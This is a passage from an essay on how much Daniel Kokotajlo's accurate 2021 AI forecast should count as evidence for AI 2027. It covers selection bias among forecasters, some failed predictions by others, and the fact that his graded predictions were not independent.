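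The number of people who wrote stories as detailed as Kokotajlo's seems closer to five than to fifty. The AI Impacts workshops were small, and few rivals appeared when he challenged his critics to write one. But many more people made bold forecasts in other forms, and any of them might have become famous for being right. *2025 in AI predictions* lists some forecasts that failed. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open mathematics problems, that year. Aschenbrenner did better, but *How did Leopold do* records that he expected AI revenue to be running at $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when the best figure was $60 billion. If revenue were tripling every year, he would have been less than six months early.

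The 35 graded predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are not independent. If language models had stopped improving in 2022, most of Kokotajlo's predictions for the next two years would have failed together. He was right that the models would keep improving and that companies would turn them into products, and many of his smaller successes followed from that.

Collier asked him how much his record should persuade her of *AI 2027*, whose second half she found implausible. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He explained that the 2021 story covers the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but includes more such steps, among them new kinds of model and an intelligence explosion. The 2021 story stops just before the part of *AI 2027* that critics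 doubt, so its accuracy is weak evidence about that part.

*AI 2027* is a better test in one respect, because it became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out, so nobody could have picked it for its success. Its authors did the fullest grading so far themselves, but they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the scoring. Its most important predictions are due soon, beginning with the automation of coding in March 2027.
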